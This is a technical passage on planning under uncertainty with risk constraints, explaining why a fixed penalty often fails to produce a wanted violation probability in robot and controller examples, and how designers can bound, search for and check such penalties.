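With the weak sensor, readings between −2 and 2 leave the robot's belief between 0.14 and 0.27, so nearly all its beliefs are close to the original 0.2. The threshold 10 / M falls through that range as M rises from 37 to 71. With no sensor, the belief is always 0.2, and the violation probability drops from 20 percent to zero at M = 50.

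The cut-off formula divides the logarithm containing M by d, so a change in M moves the cut-off further when d is small. Signal detection theory, which studies how an observer should separate signals from noise, has the same formula. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the best criterion as ln β / d′, where d′ (d here) is the sensor's ability to separate the two cases and β combines how common each case is with the payoffs for right and wrong responses. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, plots this criterion against d′ as a "line of optimal response". The robot's cut-off lies on that line when measured from the midpoint d/2.

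*Affective Bias* also notes that the probabilities and the payoffs have additive effects on the criterion. An error in the hazard's probability therefore acts like an error in the penalty, and a weak sensor magnifies both equally. Suppose M = 50 and the designer puts the hazard's probability at 0.25 when it is really 0.2. With d = 2, the true violation probability is 2.5 percent, compared with 3.2 percent if the designer had used the correct probability. With d = 0.2, it is 1.2 percent instead of 9.2, and the robot hardly ever crosses. A designer who adjusts M carefully for a weak sensor therefore needs to know the hazard rate equally well.

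### What a smooth response requires

The violation probability responds smoothly to M when the planner has many finely spaced options that lie on a strictly concave curve. Fine spacing without strict concavity isn't enough. The probability jumps, or nearly jumps, when there are few options, the sensor is weak, or the curve has a gap.

In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) study fully observed decision problems that are "atomless", meaning that no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action. They prove that in such a problem, with discounting and bounded rewards, a deterministic policy can match the expected rewards and costs of any randomised one. The policy can base its choices on chance variation in the state instead of on a coin toss like the delivery robot's.

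The graded sensor does this for the robot at the lane, because the exact reading is partly luck. When d = 0, the reading is pure noise, but the robot can still choose to cross only when x is below some cut-off. By varying the cut-off, it can reach any violation probability from 0 to 20 percent without tossing a coin. These policies all lie on a straight line with slope 50, so they tie at M = 50, and the planner still jumps from one end of the line to the other as M passes that value. The theorem removes the gaps between options, but the curve bends only if the readings carry graded information about the hazard.

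The theorem does not cover every POMDP, even though a POMDP is equivalent to a fully observed problem in which the belief is the state, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Kim and colleagues explain that this is because the agent starts from one known belief, and with finitely many observations, each action can lead to only finitely many new beliefs.

Their counterexample has no informative observations, so the belief follows a fixed path and takes a new value at every step. The agent has one chance to collect a reward. Acting at once earns 1 and incurs a cost of 1. Acting one step later earns 0.81 and incurs a cost of 0.9, after discounting by a factor of 0.9. With a cost limit of 0.95, the best deterministic policy waits one step and earns 0.81, while a policy that acts at once with probability 0.95 and otherwise never acts earns 0.95. The agent can reach infinitely many beliefs,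 yet no deterministic policy has a cost between 0.9 and 1.

Graded readings also can't smooth a choice that the agent makes before it receives any. In the LightDark problem that Jamgochian and colleagues use, an agent starts around position 2, unsure exactly where it is, and can find its position accurately near position 10. There is a cliff beyond position 12. The agent can move by 1, 5 or 10 at a time. A first move of 10 takes it past the cliff about half the time, while a first move of 5 rarely does. The readings are continuous, but they arrive after the first move, so they can't give the agent an option between 5 and 10.

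Sometimes the designer can adjust the sensor as well as the policy. In *Joint Design and Separation Principle for Opportunistic Spectrum Access*, Chen, Zhao and Swami return to the wireless device that borrows a licensed channel, with the collision limit applied to the times when the channel is busy. The device's detector sometimes misses a transmission. If the detector is fixed and its miss rate differs from the limit, the best policy has to randomise. When the miss rate is below the limit, for example, the device should sometimes transmit even after a "busy" reading, to use up the remaining allowance. If the designer can also tune the detector, the best design sets the miss rate equal to the limit, and the device acts on the reading without randomising. Their proof uses the fact that the curve of detections against false alarms is concave.

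The same works for the robot at the lane. A 5 percent limit allows it to cross in 25 percent of hazardous cases, and the two-reading sensor misses 15 percent of hazards. The best policy therefore crosses after every "clear" reading and after about 12 percent of "hazard" readings, which earns 7.4 points. With the graded sensor at d = 2, the robot can use a cut-off of 1.33 and earn 7.8 points without randomizing. The graded sensor does better because it lets the robot take its extra risks on the readings that look safest, rather than on a random sample of "hazard" readings.

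A plot of results can make a staircase look like a curve. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) solves a driving problem for several weightings of efficiency against safety and joins the results with straight lines. This is reasonable for its purpose of comparing planners, but if a designer reads a risk off a line between two solved points, there may be no penalty that produces that risk.

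### Repeated sensing

If the robot at the lane takes two readings from the 85 percent sensor before deciding, and their errors are independent, it can end up with any of three beliefs instead of two. Two "hazard" readings raise the belief to 0.889, one of each leaves it at 0.2, and two "clear" readings lower it to 0.0077. The switching values become 11.2, 50 and about 1,294.

| M | Violation probability, one reading | Violation probability, two readings |
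|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 5.55% |
| 30 | 3% | 5.55% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.45% |
| 500 | 0 | 0.45% |

At M = 30, the second reading nearly doubles the violation probability. With one reading, the robot refuses whenever the sensor indicates a hazard. With two, it goes ahead when they disagree, because its belief in a hazard is then 0.2, below the threshold of 0.33. This raises its expected reward before the penalty from 7.1 to 8.4, which is more than the increase in expected penalty at 30 points per violation. Better information always lets the planner achieve at least as high a penalised score, but it doesn't always make the robot safer, so a penalty that kept violations within the limit may no longer do so after the sensor improves.

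The agent can also choose when to stop sensing. In the discounted tiger problem with no last step, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy, starting from even odds, is to listen until one side leads by two readings. Each reading in favour of one side multiplies that side's odds by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, so the possible error rates are far apart. The error rates below are for a simpler game, without discounting, that ends when the agent opens a door.

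| Lead before opening | Chance of the wrong door | Average number of listens | Penalties that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 4 to 53 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 4.2 | 53 to 316 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 5.7 | 316 to about 1,790 |

(In the original problem the tiger moves and the game restarts after each door, so the same penalty can call for a different lead.)

Repeated sensing thus adds steps at the low-risk end. Each step cuts the remaining risk by a factor of more than five, and reaching the next step requires a penalty about six times as large.

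A weaker sensor makes these steps finer, the opposite of its effect when the robot gets only one reading. When Kaelbling and colleagues tried a sensor that is right 65 percent of the time, the required lead rose from two to five. Each reading from this sensor multiplies the odds by only about 1.9. In the simpler game, the chance of the wrong door falls from 13.5 percent to 7.8, 4.3, 2.4 and 1.3 percent as M passes 59, 106, 186 and 330. The designer gets finer control, but the robot takes longer to act, since a lead of five takes about 15 listens on average.

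Averaging n graded readings multiplies d by the square root of n, so a robot with the weak sensor (d = 0.2) needs 100 readings to respond to M as smoothly as a robot with d = 2 does after one.

All these figures rest on the assumption that the errors are independent, but errors often aren't. If a dirty lens causes one false "clear", it will probably cause the next one too. Suppose the second reading always repeats the first, but the planner's model treats the two as independent. At M = 500, the robot crosses after two "clear" readings because it calculates a belief of 0.0077, when the correct belief is still 0.042. The planner predicts a violation probability of 0.45 percent, but the real one is 3 percent.

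## Published cases in which no penalty gave the wanted risk

The delivery robot and the vehicle lane are invented examples. Planning researchers have also published a few cases, and later papers cite the one from work on disaster response.

### The first-responder problem

Undurti and How (2010), in *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, modeled planning for a team of human and robotic first responders in an urban area as a POMDP with constraints. They report in the abstract that even in a relatively simple planning problem, replacing the constraints with large penalties did not lead to good solutions. The abstract includes no penalty values or violation probabilities.

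Later authors state the result more strongly. Ayton and Williams say the paper showed that in some problems with a limit on the probability of failure, no value of M gives the optimal policy. Xiao (2019), in *Risk-Aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant*, says it showed that a suitable penalty may not exist, and adds that a planner with risk in its reward can "switch abruptly between being too conservative and too risky".

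A large penalty can fail in a problem that a moderate penalty would solve. With a 5 percent limit, the warehouse cart should follow its sensor, and any penalty M between 20 and 170 makes it do so. At M = 1,000, it always takes the wide aisle. Once M is large enough, the planner chooses the policy with the lowest possible violation probability and uses reward only to break ties. A very large penalty is therefore a poor choice whenever the designer is willing to accept some risk in exchange for reward. Showing that no penalty works requires ruling out the moderate ones too, as with the three delivery routes.

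As a remedy, Undurti and How kept reward and constraint cost in separate sums. Before the mission, their algorithm computes a cautious policy that keeps constraint cost as low as it can. During the mission, it looks ahead a fixed number of steps from the current belief. At the end of each branch, it uses the cautious policy to estimate the remaining constraint cost, and it discards branches that are unsafe by this estimate. It then picks the most rewarding remaining branch.

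Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the search looks three steps ahead. One branch has a 0.02 chance of violation within those steps and ends where even the cautious policy would add 0.04. The algorithm discards this branch because the total is 0.06, although the risk within the first three steps is below the limit. A second branch has a 0.03 chance of violation in those steps and adds 0.01 afterwards, so the algorithm keeps it with a total of 0.04. The algorithm never converts risk into points of reward. It would choose the careful route from the three delivery routes under a 5 percent limit.

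The method depends on the estimate of future risk at the end of each branch. Ayton and Williams point out that a planner with a short horizon can't guarantee without one that it will stay within the limit later, and that obtaining one may mean searching many states. Undurti and How demonstrated their algorithm on one example problem, where its policies were comparable to those of an offline algorithm for constrained POMDPs. The comparison supports the algorithm but isn't further evidence about penalties.

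Undurti kept the separate risk limit in later work. *Planning under uncertainty and constraints for teams of autonomous agents* (Undurti, 2011) models search and rescue after an urban disaster as a fully observed decision problem with constraints and formally defines risk. *A decentralized approach to multi-agent planning in the presence of constraints* also treats teams of unmanned vehicles and defines risk as the probability of violating the constraints. Its planner maximises reward while keeping this risk below a stated threshold. The limit is harder to apply to a team. Undurti's first decentralised method restricted how much risk each vehicle could take, which made it harder for vehicles to adapt when conditions changed. He then introduced a method that lets vehicles reach a consensus and take more risk.

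### One decision, three actions

Ayton and Williams give a counterexample in which the agent chooses once among three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃. The highest acceptable probability of failure is 0.004 times the expected reward, so an action worth 50 points may fail 20 percent of the time. Action a₃ exceeds its limit, and a₂ is the most rewarding action that stays within its limit. With a penalty M, the planner chooses a₃ when M is below 125 and a₁ when M is above 125. At exactly 125, a₁ and a₃ tie for best, so no value of M makes the planner choose a₂.

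These facts show that the example works in the same way as the three delivery routes. The planner chooses a₁ at every large M, so no action has a lower risk than a₁. This means a₁ also meets the risk limit, and since a₂ is the best permitted action, a₂ must earn more than a₁ and be riskier. At M = 125, a₂ scores less than the other two, so going from a₁ to a₂ adds less than 125 points per unit of extra risk, and going from a₂ to a₃ adds more than 125. The slope therefore increases from left to right, which puts a₂ under the upper concave envelope.

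The numbers below are not Ayton and Williams's own, but they give the same behaviour at the same penalties.

| Action | Reward | Risk | Highest risk allowed | Score at M = 100 | Score at M = 125 | Score at M = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 40 | 0 | 0.16 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| a₂ | 55 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| a₃ | 90 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

The penalty also fails when the limit is constant instead of changing with the reward. If the designer accepts a failure probability of 0.22 for every action, a₃ is still too risky, a₂ is still the best action allowed, and the scores in the table don't change. The same holds for Ayton and Williams's own numbers, whatever they are, if the constant limit equals the one that applies to a₂. Action a₃ earns at least as much as a₂, so its own limit is at least as high, and because its failure probability exceeds that limit, it also exceeds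 the constant one.

Building the moving limit into the penalty doesn't help either. Suppose the designer subtracts M × (p − 0.004R) from R, so that a policy gains points for staying under its limit and loses points for going over. The score is then (1 + 0.004M) × R − M × p. Dividing by 1 + 0.004M doesn't change the ranking and leaves an ordinary penalty of M / (1 + 0.004M), and no ordinary penalty selects a₂.

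Ayton and Williams also describe a tuning procedure that Geibel and Wysotzki used in 2005. It solves the penalised problem repeatedly, reducing M while the resulting policy obeys a constant risk limit. With the numbers in the table and a limit of 0.22, the planner would choose a₁ at a high M and keep choosing it until M fell below 125. It would then switch to a₃, which breaks the limit, so the search would go back to a₁. The designer would get a safe policy worth 40 points and would not learn from the search that a permitted action worth 55 exists.

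### What the later papers add

Khonji and colleagues mention the sensitivity to M in one sentence of their introduction, citing Undurti and How, but they run no penalty experiment to support the claim.

Xiao's account is longer, but it comes in a review of earlier research. His dissertation concerns a tethered drone that flies beside a remotely operated ground robot and gives the operator a second view, for instance in a damaged nuclear plant. A better viewpoint may require a riskier flight, so the planner has to trade the quality of the view against the risk. Xiao cites the 2010 result as a reason not to combine the two in a single reward. He is also dissatisfied with risk limits, because people have no clear basis for choosing them. He notes that it is hard to compare the value of a scientific discovery with the loss of the robot.

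He proposes dividing the reward collected along a path by the path's risk and preferring the path with the highest ratio. This removes the need to choose a weight, but it still can't select the missing policies, which lie below the envelope. Suppose every policy's risk p is above zero, and let k be the highest ratio of reward R to risk p. Then R − k × p is at most zero for every policy and exactly zero for the policy with the highest ratio, so that policy is also a best policy at a penalty of M = k.

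The ratio also doesn't depend on how much risk the designer will accept. If the delivery robot's detour had a 1 percent risk instead of none, the ratios would be 6,000 for the detour, 1,750 for the careful route and 1,000 for the direct one. The robot would take the detour whether the limit was 2 percent or 20 percent. This may suit Xiao's application, where the main aim is to reach a good viewpoint safely, but it doesn't help someone who has to meet a stated limit.

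### A weight that reached its target

In a more recent experiment, adjusting a single weight worked. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a small vehicle that has to reach a target within 15 time steps without entering an unsafe region. The vehicle knows its position, but random disturbances affect its movement and steering. Its cost is the sum of its speeds over the run, which is roughly the distance it drives. In one environment, a short route to the target goes through a narrow slit in the unsafe region, and a longer route goes around the region.

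Schmid and colleagues' planner gives a reward of λ for each successful run. This is equivalent to a penalty of λ for each failure, because the two objectives differ by the constant λ for every policy. A run fails if the vehicle enters the unsafe region or doesn't reach the target in time. They computed a policy for each of four values of λ and simulated each policy 1,000 times.

| λ | Success rate | Failure rate | Average cost of a successful run |
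|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 12.41 |
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 12.63 |
| 18 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 14.61 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 16.99 |

At λ = 14 the vehicle uses the slit as a shortcut, and at λ = 20 it chooses the long way round. At λ = 18 it follows a policy in between, an option the delivery robot didn't have when choosing between routes. Random disturbances probably help, because the vehicle can decide its next move based on where they have carried it, much as the robot at the lane could use the exact value of a graded reading.

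However, the failure rate responds very unevenly to λ. Raising λ from 14 to 16 changes the failure rate by one percentage point, which is within the error of 1,000 simulations. Raising λ from 18 to 20 cuts the failure rate from 36 percent to 4 percent.

A rough calculation from the table suggests why. Multiplying the success rate by the average cost of a successful run gives the cost that successful runs add to the overall average, which is 5.9 at λ = 16, 9.4 at λ = 18 and 16.3 at λ = 20. Going from the first of these policies to the next costs about 20 per unit of extra success, and going on to the last costs about 22. These slopes are nearly equal, so the three policies lie almost on a straight line and almost tie when λ is near that slope. The weak sensor produced the same kind of response. (The estimated slopes are slightly higher than the values of λ at which the policy changed. The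 simulations are random and the planner works on a coarse grid, so an exact match isn't to be expected.)

Schmid and colleagues then set a target success rate of 0.6 in four environments and searched for a λ that would produce it. They used what they call a "heuristic line-search", in which one tries a value, looks at the result and moves the value up or down. Solving the problem for each trial value took 80 to 110 seconds.

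The search came close to the target success rate of 0.6. The success rate can be calculated from the average costs that the paper reports for successful runs, failed runs and all runs. In the slit environment, these are 14.31, 6.75 and 11.39, which implies a success rate of 0.61. The implied rates for all four environments lie between 0.57 and 0.62. With 1,000 runs in each environment, chance alone could explain the differences from 0.6.

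A line search doesn't guarantee such a result in general, because it can't find a policy that no λ selects. The paper also describes a procedure that converges to the best policy for a given target. It narrows λ to a small interval, then chooses at random between the policies at its two ends, like the coin toss between the detour and the direct route.

A target of 0.6 is also an easier test than most safety limits because it lies in the middle of the range, where a deviation of two percentage points hardly matters. A designer with a 5 percent limit on failures would set λ near 20 in this environment, where a small error in λ could multiply the failure rate.

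### When failing is cheap

Schmid and colleagues ran this search with a modified objective. The planner usually minimises the average cost of all runs, including failed ones, but theirs minimises only the cost of successful runs, because the battery use of a crashed drone does not matter. Changing λ affects the two formulations very differently.

Under the usual formulation, the vehicle sometimes stayed near its starting point instead of heading for the target. In the slit environment, failed runs had an average cost of 0.68 and successful runs 16.23. The paper reports that the average cost of all runs rose linearly with the required success rate, while the cost of a successful run stayed the same; the requirement changed only how often the vehicle stayed near its starting point.

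A fixed penalty works worst when the tradeoff between success and cost is a straight line. In the slit environment, each extra unit of success adds about 16.23 − 0.68 = 15.55 to the cost. If λ is below that value, the planner does best by giving up in every run, and if λ is above it, by setting out in every run. As with the delivery robot at M = 400, a success rate in between, such as 60 percent, requires a random mixture of the two, and no fixed λ makes that mixture the only best choice.

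The paper includes a one-step example with the same property, although it uses the example to compare the two formulations. The agent chooses between an action that costs nothing and always fails and one that costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The required success rate is 25 percent. Under the usual formulation, the only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin between the two actions, which succeeds 25 percent of the time at an average cost of 0.5. A planner that receives λ for each success takes the costly action when 0.5 × λ is more than 1, so it never succeeds if λ is below 2. If λ is above 2, it succeeds 50 percent of the time at twice the necessary cost. If the designer rules out randomisation, the costly action is the right choice, and any λ above 2 selects it.

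When only successful runs count toward the cost, giving up no longer lowers it. The vehicle then fails only when a low-cost route goes wrong, and it can choose from many such routes at different distances from the unsafe region. In the slit environment, counting only successful runs raised the average cost of all runs from 9.46 to 11.39 but lowered the cost of a successful run from 16.23 to 14.31.

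Designers can accidentally set penalties so that failing loses fewer points than reaching the goal. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, needs 30 steps to reach its goal, and loses M = 20 points in a collision that ends the run. If it can collide on its first step, it loses 21 points by colliding and 30 by reaching the goal, so the planner will choose to collide at once. It will still do so at M = 28, but at M = 30 it will drive to the goal. The change is abrupt because a collision ends the run, and a better sensor would not make it gradual.

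### How much the small examples prove

Ayton and Williams's example with three actions shows that a risk limit may have no penalty that selects the best permitted policy. Better computation can't remove the problem, because the example doesn't rely on approximation, a poor solver or a long horizon.

Their agent observes its state fully, and so does Schmid and colleagues' vehicle. The conclusion still applies to POMDPs, because a fully observed problem is a POMDP with a perfect sensor. But cases in which no penalty gives the wanted risk may be more or less common under partial observability, which can add intermediate options, as the graded reading did, or remove them, as the two-reading sensor did.

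The published examples are too few and too small to show how often a designer will meet the problem. Undurti and How's result concerns one simple planning problem, and Ayton and Williams's concerns a single decision. The restatements by Khonji and colleagues and by Xiao add no new cases. The sources also aren't fully independent, since Undurti and How, Ayton and Williams, and Khonji and colleagues all had MIT affiliations, and Williams co-wrote two of the papers. Measuring the frequency would require a collection of realistic problems, the full set of useful policies for each, and a count of the risk limits for which no penalty selects the best policy.

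A simple calculation suggests that the problem needn't be rare. If three policies increase in both risk and reward, and the middle one is placed at random between the other two on both measures, then half the time it falls below the line joining them on a plot of reward against risk. In those cases no penalty selects it.

The placement of real policies isn't random but depends on how much reward each precaution gives up. If the first precautions give up little reward and later ones give up more and more, the middle policy lies above the line and the planner will choose it under some penalty. This is true of the warehouse cart, because following the sensor removes most of the risk and adds only a few steps. Gaps are more likely when a precaution gives up a lot of reward but removes little risk until it is complete. A robot that drives most of a detour and then cuts back through the dangerous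 area travels most of the extra distance and still faces much of the danger.

The examples also don't show how much reward is at stake. In Ayton and Williams's case, the best permitted action earns less than 125 points more than a₁ for each unit of extra risk. If that action is 4 percentage points riskier than a₁, a designer who settles for a₁ loses less than 5 points. Whether that loss is serious depends on the size of the other rewards, and for some designers it will be worth accepting in order to use a standard solver.

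## Choosing a penalty and testing the result

A designer who uses a standard solver still has to find a suitable M. Ayton and Williams warn that no method estimates a satisfactory value in advance, so the designer has to solve the planning problem several times with different penalties. Some preparation shortens this search, and a separate test afterwards checks whether the chosen policy stays within the risk limit.

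### Decide what the penalty charges for

The designer should decide whether to apply the penalty M once per run or at every unsafe step before choosing its value, because the same M can lead the planner to different policies in the two cases. To limit the probability of any violation, the designer should apply M once, at the first violation.

The designer also has to decide whether a violation ends the run. Ending it cancels all later rewards, which adds to the penalty if those rewards would have been positive and counteracts it if they would have been negative. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (first published in 2005), Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) control a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller loses points when the outflow strays from its ideal rate, and it breaks the constraint when the tank level leaves a set range. They end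 the run at the first violation and give the rest of it a value of zero, the best score possible from there. The constraint limits the chance of any violation, so further violations make no difference once one has happened. A controller that had already failed could therefore earn that score by holding the ideal outflow until the end.

Discounting can greatly shrink a distant penalty. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 1,000 that is fifty steps away counts as 1,000 × 0.95^50, or about 77. Suppose a shortcut gains 10 points now and adds a 10 percent chance of a violation fifty steps later. The expected penalty is only 7.7 points, so the planner takes the shortcut. If the violation were ten steps away, the expected penalty would be about 60 points and the planner would avoid the shortcut.

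In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) cancel the effect of discounting by dividing the penalty at step t by γ^t. At step fifty, the robot would lose about 13,000 points, which discounting reduces to 1,000. The penalty then depends on the step number, so the designer has to add that number to the state. If the run has a fixed length, it may be simpler not to discount.

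### Find a penalty that is certainly large enough

Let R_max be the highest expected reward of any policy, ignoring the penalty, and R_safe the highest expected reward of a policy that never breaks the constraint. Solving the problem with M = 0 gives R_max. For R_safe, the designer can use the expected reward of any policy known to be safe, such as standing still, though this gives a larger bound.

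Suppose that the designer wants no violations at all, and that every policy that can break the constraint does so with probability at least η. Such a policy scores at most R_max − M × η. The best safe policy pays no penalty and scores R_safe. The safe policy therefore wins whenever

M > (R_max − R_safe) / η.

For the delivery robot, the smallest risk above zero is the careful route's 4 percent, so the bound is (100 − 60) / 0.04 = 1,000. The robot switches to the detour at 400. The bound is too high because it combines the direct route's reward with the careful route's risk, and no policy has both. Randomised policies don't change the result, even though their risk can be arbitrarily small, because each one's score is an average of deterministic policies' scores and can't exceed the best of them.

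The bound fails when η can be arbitrarily small. The robot at the vehicle lane with the graded sensor can always make a violation less likely by lowering its cut-off, but it can't rule one out. At any finite M, it still crosses when the reading is low enough. With d = 2 and M = 10,000, it crosses in front of a hazard in about 17 runs per million.

If the number of policies is finite, η is above zero, but η may be too small to use. Suppose the robot can take ten readings, without losing points, from the sensor that is right 85 percent of the time. If it crosses only when all ten readings are "clear", its violation probability is 0.2 × 0.15^10, or about one in a billion. The bound is then nearly 9 billion points for a crossing worth 10.

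Designers who accept some risk can use a different bound, which doesn't involve η. Jiang and colleagues derive it in one of their proofs. Let π be the best policy at penalty M. It scores at least as much as the best safe policy, so R(π) − M × p(π) ≥ R_safe. Its reward is at most R_max. Combining the two gives

p(π) ≤ (R_max − R_safe) / M.

A penalty of at least (R_max − R_safe) / δ keeps the violation probability within the risk limit δ, provided the solver finds the optimal policy. For the delivery robot with a 5 percent limit, this gives a minimum penalty of 40 / 0.05 = 800.

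Using the penalty that guarantees the limit can give up a lot of reward. In the lane example, with the graded sensor and a 2 percent limit, the bound is 10 / 0.02 = 500. At that penalty, the violation probability is about 0.24 percent and the robot earns 3.2 points. A penalty of about 80 also meets the limit, and the robot earns 6.3. The bound is therefore a good starting point for a search for smaller penalties that still meet the limit.

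Sometimes no policy is completely safe. In a harder version of the tank problem, where the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits, the lowest risk Geibel and Wysotzki reached was 6.2 percent. With that controller, no penalty would bring the risk down to 5 percent. If the least risky policy has reward R₀ and violation probability p₀, the same argument gives p(π) ≤ p₀ + (R_max − R₀) / M. The designer should therefore find p₀ first, and look for better sensors or a different task if p₀ is above the limit.

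### Constraints that allow no violation

For a constraint that must never be broken, a penalty can work very well. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study systems in which the controller sees the full state and each action has only one possible outcome. They divide the states into those from which the controller can avoid failure forever and those from which failure is unavoidable. A robot that has just driven off a ledge is in the second group, although it hasn't hit the ground yet.

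They prove that if failure always follows within T steps once it is unavoidable, some finite penalty is sufficient. Above that penalty, every best controller for the penalised problem is safe from every state where safety is possible, and earns as much as any safe controller can. In discrete time, their threshold is

M* = [r_doomed × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in) / γ − V_min] / γ^T.

Here r_doomed is the highest reward per step in a state where failure is unavoidable, r_out is the highest reward for an action that leads to such a state, and r_in is the lowest reward for an action that leads to a state where safety is still possible. V_min is the lowest total reward that the best safe controller earns from any state where safety is possible.

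The first term is the most reward the controller can collect on its way to failure. The penalty has to outweigh this and any other advantage over staying safe, but it may come up to T steps later, so it is discounted by as much as γ^T and the threshold is divided by that factor. Suppose doomed states give a reward of 1 per step, all other rewards are zero and γ = 0.95. The threshold is about 16 when failure takes at most 10 steps, 255 when it takes 50, and 3,500 when it takes 100.

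This result resembles the bound with η. Because outcomes are certain, a controller from a given start either fails or doesn't, so η is 1. Only discounting weakens the penalty. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise designers to apply the penalty at the earliest event that makes failure inevitable. For the robot on the ledge, that event is going over the edge. But designers rarely know exactly where failure becomes inevitable.

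The ledge example has an exact solution. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time while it drives along a shelf to safety and gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, so without a penalty it jumps. Rewards a time t away have weight e^(−t/τ). With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2, a fall lasting 1 and τ = 1, the penalty must exceed a threshold of about 4.4 to prevent the jump. If the fall lasts 5, the threshold is 295. Increasing τ, which gives later rewards more weight, doesn't always lower the threshold. With a fall lasting 1, the threshold drops from 6.9 to 4.2 as τ rises from 0.5 to 1.5, but then climbs towards 6 because the long drive to safety counts almost in full.

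Above the threshold, a larger penalty does no harm in theory, since the best controller never incurs it. The result doesn't hold for a risk limit above zero. Massiani and colleagues show this with a single decision in which the best policy takes a failing action with probability 0.1. Only one penalty makes that policy optimal, and at that penalty every other probability of taking the action is equally good, as every mixture of routes was for the delivery robot at M = 400.

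The paper proves the result only for systems without random disturbances. The researchers expect it to extend to systems with disturbances if the controller can keep the system within some set of safe states whatever the disturbance. If no such set exists, they recommend a limit on risk and expect penalties to harm performance. Many POMDPs have no such set, because a robot that can't see a hazard can seldom rule out a collision and still do its job.

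### Search downwards from a safe value

Geibel and Wysotzki implement their falling penalty by maximising ξ × R − p, where ξ is the weight on reward R and p is the risk. For ξ > 0, dividing by ξ gives R − p / ξ, which has an ordinary penalty of M = 1 / ξ. They start at ξ = 0, where only risk counts, so the first solution shows whether any policy can meet the risk limit. They then raise ξ in small steps, starting each solve from the previous solution, until the risk exceeds the limit.

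They first tried this on a grid of 36 squares. Eleven squares along two edges are dangerous and end the run. One goal lies close to them and another in the far corner, and the agent moves in an unintended direction 21 percent of the time. The limit was a risk of 13 percent from every other starting square. The policy with the least risk met the limit everywhere and had an average value of 0.442, while the policy with the highest value, 0.46, broke it from two squares. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64, a penalty of roughly 1.6, with a policy between the two that met the limit everywhere. (The conversion is only approximate here, because they discounted the reward but not the risk.)

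The step size matters because equal steps in ξ produce very unequal steps in M. For the robot at the lane with the two-reading sensor and a 5 percent limit, raising ξ from 0 to 0.1 drops the penalty from infinity to 10, and the robot always crosses. The search then stops and returns the previous policy, which never crosses and earns nothing. With steps of 0.01, the next penalty after infinity is 100, and the robot follows its sensor, meets the limit and earns 7.1 points.

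In the tank problem, the risk and reward of the learned policies generally rose with ξ, but with some variation. Geibel and Wysotzki found it better to choose the policy with the highest reward among those under the risk limit than to take the largest ξ. This is sensible whenever the solver is inexact, because a single solution can exceed the limit by chance and stop the search too early.

### Use bisection to recognise a jump

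Bisection is quicker than lowering the penalty in small steps. The designer starts with two penalties, a lower one at which the policy breaks the risk limit and a higher one at which it doesn't, and solves the problem at the midpoint. If the new policy breaks the limit, the midpoint becomes the lower end, and otherwise it becomes the upper end. Each solve halves the interval, and the penalty at which the violation probability crosses the limit stays inside it because that probability never rises as the penalty M increases.

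The table compares the delivery robot under a 5 percent limit with the robot at the lane, which has the graded sensor (d = 2) and a 2 percent limit. Both searches start with penalties of 0 and 1,000.

| Solves | Delivery robot: interval for M | Risk at the two ends | Robot at the lane: interval for M | Risk at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 to 500 | 10% and 0 | 0 to 250 | 20% and 0.6% |
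| 6 | 390.6 to 406.3 | 10% and 0 | 78.1 to 93.8 | 2.05% and 1.71% |
| 10 | 399.4 to 400.4 | 10% and 0 | 80.1 to 81.1 | 2.00% and 1.98% |

For the robot at the lane, the two risks approach the limit as the two penalties converge, and the designer can use the upper penalty. For the delivery robot, the penalties also converge, but the risks stay ten percentage points apart. The search has found a switching value, so trying more penalties between the two ends will not produce a risk near 5 percent.

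A steep but continuous risk curve can look broken until the interval is very narrow. With the weak sensor (d = 0.2), both ends have a risk near 5 percent only once the interval is a point or two wide. The designer can stop when the interval is narrower than the uncertainty in the model's numbers. If the risks at the two ends are still far apart then, it makes little practical difference whether the curve is broken or just very steep.

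When the designer knows the reward and risk of both end policies exactly, solving once at the penalty where they tie can show whether the jump between them is real. The direct route and the detour tie at M = 40 / 0.10 = 400. If no policy scores higher than these two at that penalty, none lies above the line joining them on the plot of reward against risk, and the jump is real. If the planner finds a better policy, that policy replaces one of the end policies.

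For the robot at the lane with the two-reading sensor and a 2 percent risk limit, always crossing and never crossing tie at M = 50. Both score zero there, while following the sensor scores 5.6 points. Following the sensor has a 3 percent risk, which is over the limit, so it replaces always crossing as the riskier policy in the comparison. It ties with never crossing at M of about 237, where no other policy scores higher. The designer has now confirmed, with four solves including the two for the starting policies, that the best policy jumps from following the sensor to never crossing at that penalty.

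The switching value also shows how much reward the jump could lose. At that value, the best score plus M × δ is an upper bound on the reward of any policy within the risk limit. For the delivery robot, this bound is 80 points, so a designer who settles for the detour gives up at most 20 points, even if the search missed better policies. If 20 points matter, the designer can use a solver that takes the risk limit as a separate input.

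### Measure the violation probability separately

The penalised score hardly changes at a switching value, so it can't show whether a policy meets the limit. Ayton and Williams point out that a penalty method can guarantee a risk limit only if someone computes the chance that the policy it returns will fail.

In a small model, the designer can compute the finished policy's violation probability exactly by evaluating the policy again without discounting, with a reward of 1 at the first violation and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward equals the violation probability. Geibel and Wysotzki use this construction and suggest using the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop, even when learning uses discounted risk, which understates the true risk.

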